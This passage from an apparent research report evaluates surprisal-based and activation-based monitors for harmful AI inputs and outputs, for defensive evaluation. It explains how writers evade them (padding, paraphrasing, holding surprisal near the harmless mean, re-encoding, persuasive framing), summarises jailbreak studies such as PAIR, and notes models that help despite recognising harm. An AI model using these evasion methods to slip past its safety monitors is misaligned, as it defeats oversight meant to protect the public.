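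One way to lower the score is to pad the encrypted code with repeated bytes. If half of a file is encrypted data and the other half is a single repeated byte, its entropy is about 5 bits, well below that of ordinary code. Researchers found this padding in the Zeus malware family in 2012, but many continued to treat it as a rare exception.

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, measured how common low-entropy packing is in malware. They collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs, each flagged by more than 20 antivirus engines and with an entropy below 7 in every section. To detect packing, they ran each program on a virtual machine and checked whether it executed code that it had itself written to memory. More than 30% of the programs were packed.

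This figure covers only low-entropy malware. Anyone who assumed that low entropy meant an unpacked program would have been wrong about nearly a third of these files. Some malware writers may have kept entropy low by accident rather than to evade an entropy test, since the simplest form of encryption, which replaces each byte value with another, leaves entropy unchanged.

Mantovani and colleagues trained classifiers on all the features that earlier studies had proposed for recognising packed files without running them, but even these classifiers couldn't reliably separate packed programs from unpacked ones. The researchers could tell the difference by running the programs, because a packed program has to restore its code before it can do any harm.

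### Whether the text still reads naturally

Padding has little downside for a malware writer, because the computer skips it. A person would notice padding in an email, so the downside of evasion depends partly on whether the changes make the text sound odd.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that text sounds human when its total surprisal is close to what a reader would expect. Their "expected information hypothesis" says that for a human-like text $y$,

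$$H - \varepsilon \;\leq\; -\ln p(y) \;\leq\; H + \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the average total surprisal of natural texts and $\varepsilon$ is some margin. Text below this range tends to be dull, and text above it may be hard to follow.

They tested the idea on English stories and news summaries generated by several methods, with five people rating each text. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received significantly higher ratings than those outside that range. The worst-rated texts were mostly too predictable, so the study is stronger evidence that overly predictable text sounds unnatural than that surprising text does.

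If a text is bland enough for a low-surprisal monitor to flag, making it moderately less predictable could help it pass and also make it more pleasant to read. Its quality would suffer only if the writer made it too unpredictable.

The eleven odd words in the earlier 200-token example might bring its average surprisal within the range of harmless text, but a reader would still stumble over each of them. A rewrite that spreads the extra surprisal over many sensible word choices would sound better, though it takes more skill and may change the meaning.

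### Whether the content survives

A text can also read well and be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this problem in chatbots that had been tricked into answering. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

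$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, so refusals don't count towards the tax.

The largest drop in accuracy came from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR reduced its accuracy by 91%, which would leave it solving about 8% of those it answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26% on problems reworded to sound dangerous.

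Other methods, such as giving the model many examples of answered questions or retraining it to answer, reduced its accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy the model lost. The loss was also no smaller for larger models and no greater for harder problems. Defenders therefore can't count on a successful attack to produce useless answers.

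These jailbreaks changed the question, while a writer evading a surprisal monitor changes the answer or asks for a different style, so the numbers don't carry over. Researchers could still use the same method by having a model answer questions with known solutions, altering the answers until they pass a monitor, and counting how many are still correct.

Paraphrasing can change the facts in a text while leaving it fluent. In one example from Sadasivan and colleagues, Llama-2 repeatedly paraphrased a sports report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team. By the third round, the report still read smoothly, but the team had become Northern Ireland's, and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece had become wins over Spain and Scotland. In their human study, raters gave 88% of Llama-2's paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for grammar and text quality.

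How much such errors matter depends on the kind of harm. Propaganda and fake reviews have to sound natural to persuade people, but a wrong detail may matter little, so their writers can reword freely. Someone receiving dangerous instructions or stolen data may not mind clumsy wording or irrelevant padding, but one wrong quantity or digit could make the text useless.

A low-surprisal monitor therefore does little to constrain either kind of writer. The propagandist can paraphrase and the person passing on instructions can insert odd words, so each can choose the kind of change that least harms their purpose. Phishing is somewhat more constrained because the message has to persuade its reader and contain a working link or account number, but the writer can still keep the link and reword everything around it.

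## What other evidence adds to a surprisal monitor

An evader can raise or lower a text's surprisal, so the simplest fix is a two-sided monitor, which flags text that is either unusually predictable or unusually surprising. This limits how surprising an evader can make the text without being flagged, but it adds no new information about the text. Other monitors add information by analyzing the text's meaning or by measuring activity inside the model that processes it.

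### The arithmetic of flagging both tails

Suppose the mean surprisal of harmless texts follows a bell curve with an average of 2.8 nats and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a two-sided monitor flags any text below 2.2 or above 3.6. The lower threshold flags 6.7% of harmless texts and the upper one 2.3%, so the false-positive rate is about 9%.

If one text in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, the share of its alarms that are right is

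$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.09} \approx 0.9\%$$

Among 100,000 texts, the monitor flags 80 harmful ones and about 9,000 harmless ones.

Moving the thresholds outwards reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses most harmful texts. If harmful texts have the same spread as harmless ones, a detection rate of 80% implies that the harmful texts average about 1.86 nats. With thresholds of 1.46 and 4.14, the monitor would flag only about 81 harmless texts, but it would catch only 16 of the 100 harmful ones, so five in six alarms would still be wrong.

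These figures also depend on nobody trying to evade the monitor. A writer with a copy of the scoring model can aim for 2.8 nats, where neither threshold applies.

### Whose writing falls in the tails

False alarms are more common for some writers than for others. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the mean surprisal of human writing in Czech and English under a small Llama model. The table applies the invented thresholds of 2.2 and 3.6 to the paper's means and standard deviations, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

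| Human texts | Mean | Standard deviation | Below 2.2 | Above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English essays by Chinese students | 2.50 | 0.39 | 22% | 0.2% |
| English essays by US eighth-graders | 2.99 | 0.44 | 4% | 8% |
| Czech essays by learners | 3.48 | 0.57 | 1% | 42% |
| Czech essays by native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 0.49 | 2% | 20% |
| Czech thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 35% | 0% |
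| Czech Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 25% | 0% |

People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which lowers surprisal, and make more mistakes, which raises it. Al Ali and colleagues think mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are more complicated. A low-surprisal monitor would therefore wrongly flag many of the English learners, and adding an upper threshold would wrongly flag many of the Czech learners. Separate thresholds for each language would help, but Czech abstracts and Czech learners' essays would still be towards opposite ends of the surprisal scale.

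Commercial detectors have improved since Liang and colleagues first reported this bias in 2023. On average, the seven detectors in that study flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones. When Al Ali and colleagues ran a current detector, Plagramme, on the same essays, it flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with surprisal, so something else probably explains the remaining gap.

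Formulaic writing causes errors too. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), earlier research found that detectors were especially prone to flag literature reviews, presumably because of their formal style.

Professional human editing can make a false alarm more likely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers with professionally edited versions. The editing company's rules allowed editors to use AI tools to catch grammar mistakes but not to rewrite. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the MAGE classifier's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The researchers suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which would affect detectors that rely on token probabilities.

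The changes are more informative than the rates themselves, because Park and colleagues rescaled the output of 13 detectors and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them. Mean log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the unedited documents and Binoculars flagged almost none. A better cut-off for each detector could have changed both figures.

Low surprisal doesn't explain every difference in how often detectors flag different groups of writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Posts with lower perplexity were more likely to be flagged, but posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred who was autistic from where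 people posted.

### Monitors that read for meaning

A classifier that recognises requests for malware could flag them whether their wording is plain or unusual. One way to build such a classifier is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful.

*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with perplexity on five collections of harmful and harmless text. Asking each of eight open models directly gave average F1 scores between 83% and 87%, while a perplexity detector using the same models scored between 23% and 37%. The detector was designed to catch strange attack strings, so the result provides little evidence about low-surprisal monitors, but it shows that perplexity can be a poor substitute for meaning.

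Yang and colleagues also found a better use for token probabilities. Their method measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal, and how likely it is to begin by agreeing to help:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean log-probability of refusals} - \text{mean log-probability of agreements}$$

The F1 scores ranged from 79% to 86%, close to those from asking directly. These probabilities concern the model's reaction to the text rather than how predictable the text is.

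Specialised monitors can do worse than general models. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, researchers at the AI safety organisation CeSIA describe tests from early 2025 of commercial and open-source guardrails, which are monitors that screen a chatbot's inputs. The tests used 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. General models that classified each prompt as harmful or benign scored better overall than any of the guardrails.

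Some guardrails had apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks instead of harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware, while some guardrails flagged anything in a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated attacks but caught nothing when the researchers only changed the text's encoding.

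The tests covered only five guardrails in full, and both the guardrails and the general models have changed since. The researchers also warn that a determined attacker may still evade a highly accurate monitor. Models sometimes helped even when they recognised harm, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement of a prompt conflicted with its response about 30% of the time.

### Cheap probes of internal states

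Using a second language model to check every message is expensive. For example, according to Anthropic, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running the system.

A probe is much cheaper because it reuses work that the main model has already done. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, $h_t$. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

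$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps any number into that range.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested probes at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the main model. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

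| Monitor | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly better than the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifier | 25% | Strongest of the smaller separate models |

A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The better probe kept a moving average that gave half its weight to the newest token, and used the highest value that average reached. The moving average matters for the same reason that windows matter in a perplexity filter.

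The researchers also used a monitor that needs little compute to decide which prompts a more compute-intensive one should check. The average compute per prompt is the first monitor's compute plus the second's multiplied by the share of prompts it receives. If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and sends 5% of prompts to a classifier that uses as much as the main model, the total is 5.1%. The best combinations cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

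None of this work tested resistance to an adaptive adversary. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used prompts from human attackers who had targeted other models and didn't know about the new monitors. The researchers warn that probes could be weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

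The main model might also learn to evade a probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves this open, particularly if developers use the probe's scores to train the model.

### Entropy between the layers

A monitor can read a model's internal states without detecting harm. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal that falls between surprisal and a probe. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally makes its prediction after the last one. The researchers used the logit lens to extract provisional predictions from earlier layers, then measured how the entropy of those predictions changed over the course of the prompt.

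Their most successful measure was the share of steps in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. With $T$ tokens and $H_t$ as the entropy at token $t$, it is

$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2} \mathbf{1}\left[d\,(H_{t+1}-H_t) > 0\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The direction $d$ is −1 for Llama and Qwen, where entropy tended to fall in harmful prompts, and +1 for Gemma, where it tended to rise. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, the average AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma.

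The signal failed when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones that resembled harmful requests. The AUROC fell to about 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, so the monitor usually ranked the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful. They did not compare the signal with simple measures such as prompt length, or test it against adaptive attacks.

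### When a monitor copies the model's refusals

A monitor can also succeed by detecting that the model is about to refuse, which makes it a poor safeguard against attacks that stop the model from refusing. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, looked for this problem in 15 open models by testing 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts included misspelled, persuasive and disguised versions of existing requests, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming words.

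For a fair comparison, they counted how many harmless prompts each model refused, typically about one in twenty, and set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught.

| Monitor | Caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
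| Text classifier with the same training examples | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Latent Guard, an earlier monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Reading the activations just before the reply gave the best result in the table, but the median improvement over a model's own refusal was only 7 percentage points.

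Mishra and colleagues then checked whether that improvement came from an independent judgement. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor picks out the prompts A refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their measure of copying is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the two monitors agreed on every prompt's score, $\Pi$ would be zero, because B answered every prompt that A refused. If each monitor follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive. $\Pi$ was between 0.05 and 0.15 for readings at the end of the request, but at least 0.25 for every reading that clearly did better than the refusals. The monitors that caught more were therefore mostly detecting the model's decision, including hesitation that didn't end in an outright refusal.

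Persuasive wording often got past all of these safeguards at once. Each of the three models that the researchers examined more closely answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed requests without triggering Llama Guard 3 or Latent Guard at either position. A monitor based on meaning can therefore still be sensitive to a request's wording.

The study probably underestimates refusals, because it recognised them by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 replies that this method counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Correcting the labels would make the monitors at the end of the request look worse compared with refusals. A separate decision model, Jev, beat both the refusals and the activation monitors, but it requires sending every prompt to an outside service.

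### When two signals are better than one

Combining monitors helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each catch 70% of harmful texts and flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The last column again assumes that one text in 1,000 is harmful.

| Rule | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one monitor | 70% | 5% | 1.4% |
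| Flag if either monitor does | 91% | 9.75% | 0.9% |
| Flag only if both do | 49% | 0.25% | 16% |

If the monitors always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the results in the first row. In between, the chance that both miss a harmful text depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their misses. If each misses a share $m$, it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 30%, both miss 9% of harmful texts when $\rho$ is 0, and 19.5% when it is 0.5.

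Evasion can lower these detection rates. Suppose the monitors' errors remain independent, and a rewrite lowers the first monitor's detection rate from 70% to 20% but leaves the second's at 70%. A rule that flags a text when either monitor does would still catch 76% of rewritten texts, but a rule that requires both to agree would catch only 14%. If the rewrite lowers both rates to 20%, the either-monitor rule would catch only 36%.

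In the earlier 200-token example, the same eleven insertions moved mean surprisal, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars towards the human range, so adding another surprisal score is unlikely to help much against odd words. A search of stored outputs or a classifier based on meaning is more likely to make different mistakes.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more jailbreak attempts than either did alone. The two monitors' scores on these attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier had learned from similar data, so the lower correlation probably came from differences in what they could observe.

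Surprisal might similarly help a monitor that checks meaning. Re-encoding a request defeated some of the guardrails that CeSIA tested, but it would probably also push the text's surprisal above the upper threshold of a two-sided monitor. Fluent persuasion is harder to catch because it can mislead a monitor that checks meaning while keeping surprisal in the ordinary range.

A surprisal monitor takes little compute, so it could run first and decide which texts a slower classifier checks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose this role for CPD Online. In the two-sided example, suppose the second classifier catches 90% of the harmful texts it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 texts, it would flag 72 harmful and about 90 harmless ones, so 44% of alarms would be correct, compared with 0.9% for the surprisal monitor alone.

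But a writer could keep a text from reaching the second classifier by holding its surprisal near 2.8 nats. If evasion is likely, adding surprisal to the classifier's other evidence is safer than using it to select which texts the classifier checks.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a surprisal monitor should give the adversary a realistic chance of evading it. At a minimum, the adversary should know how the monitor works, see its scores, and have a copy of the scoring model if it is public. Testers should also try several evasion methods and report how success grows with the number of attempts.

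The false-positive rate has to stay fixed throughout. Testers should set the threshold on one collection of harmless texts and check it on another that includes official letters, technical writing and work by second-language writers. They also need many texts, because finding no false alarms among 300 independent texts is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts without a false alarm.

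An evasion should count as successful only if the altered text is still harmful. Otherwise, turning a dangerous answer into nonsense would count as success. Testers have to measure the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses under an attack, separately for each attack because it varies. In one check by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another.

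Their main experiment is a useful model for such a test. They set the classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then paid people to find jailbreaks. An automated judge compared each answer with one from an unprotected model, using a list of details that would make an answer dangerous. An answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of those details as the unprotected model's answer. To count as a serious vulnerability, a jailbreak had to produce harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

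People found one serious vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The system would have refused only 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic. But the attackers worked by sending queries, which is a weaker position than having a copy of the monitor's scoring model. The paid attackers had found five serious vulnerabilities in an earlier version, but no single jailbreak that made it answer every target question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that worked on most target questions in that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

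For AI-text detectors, Cheng and colleagues' test of guided paraphrasing meets the first two requirements. But they were testing whether detectors could recognise machine authorship, so the rewritten texts had to stay readable but didn't need to be harmful. A test of a low-surprisal monitor for harm would also have to check that the rewritten texts were still harmful.
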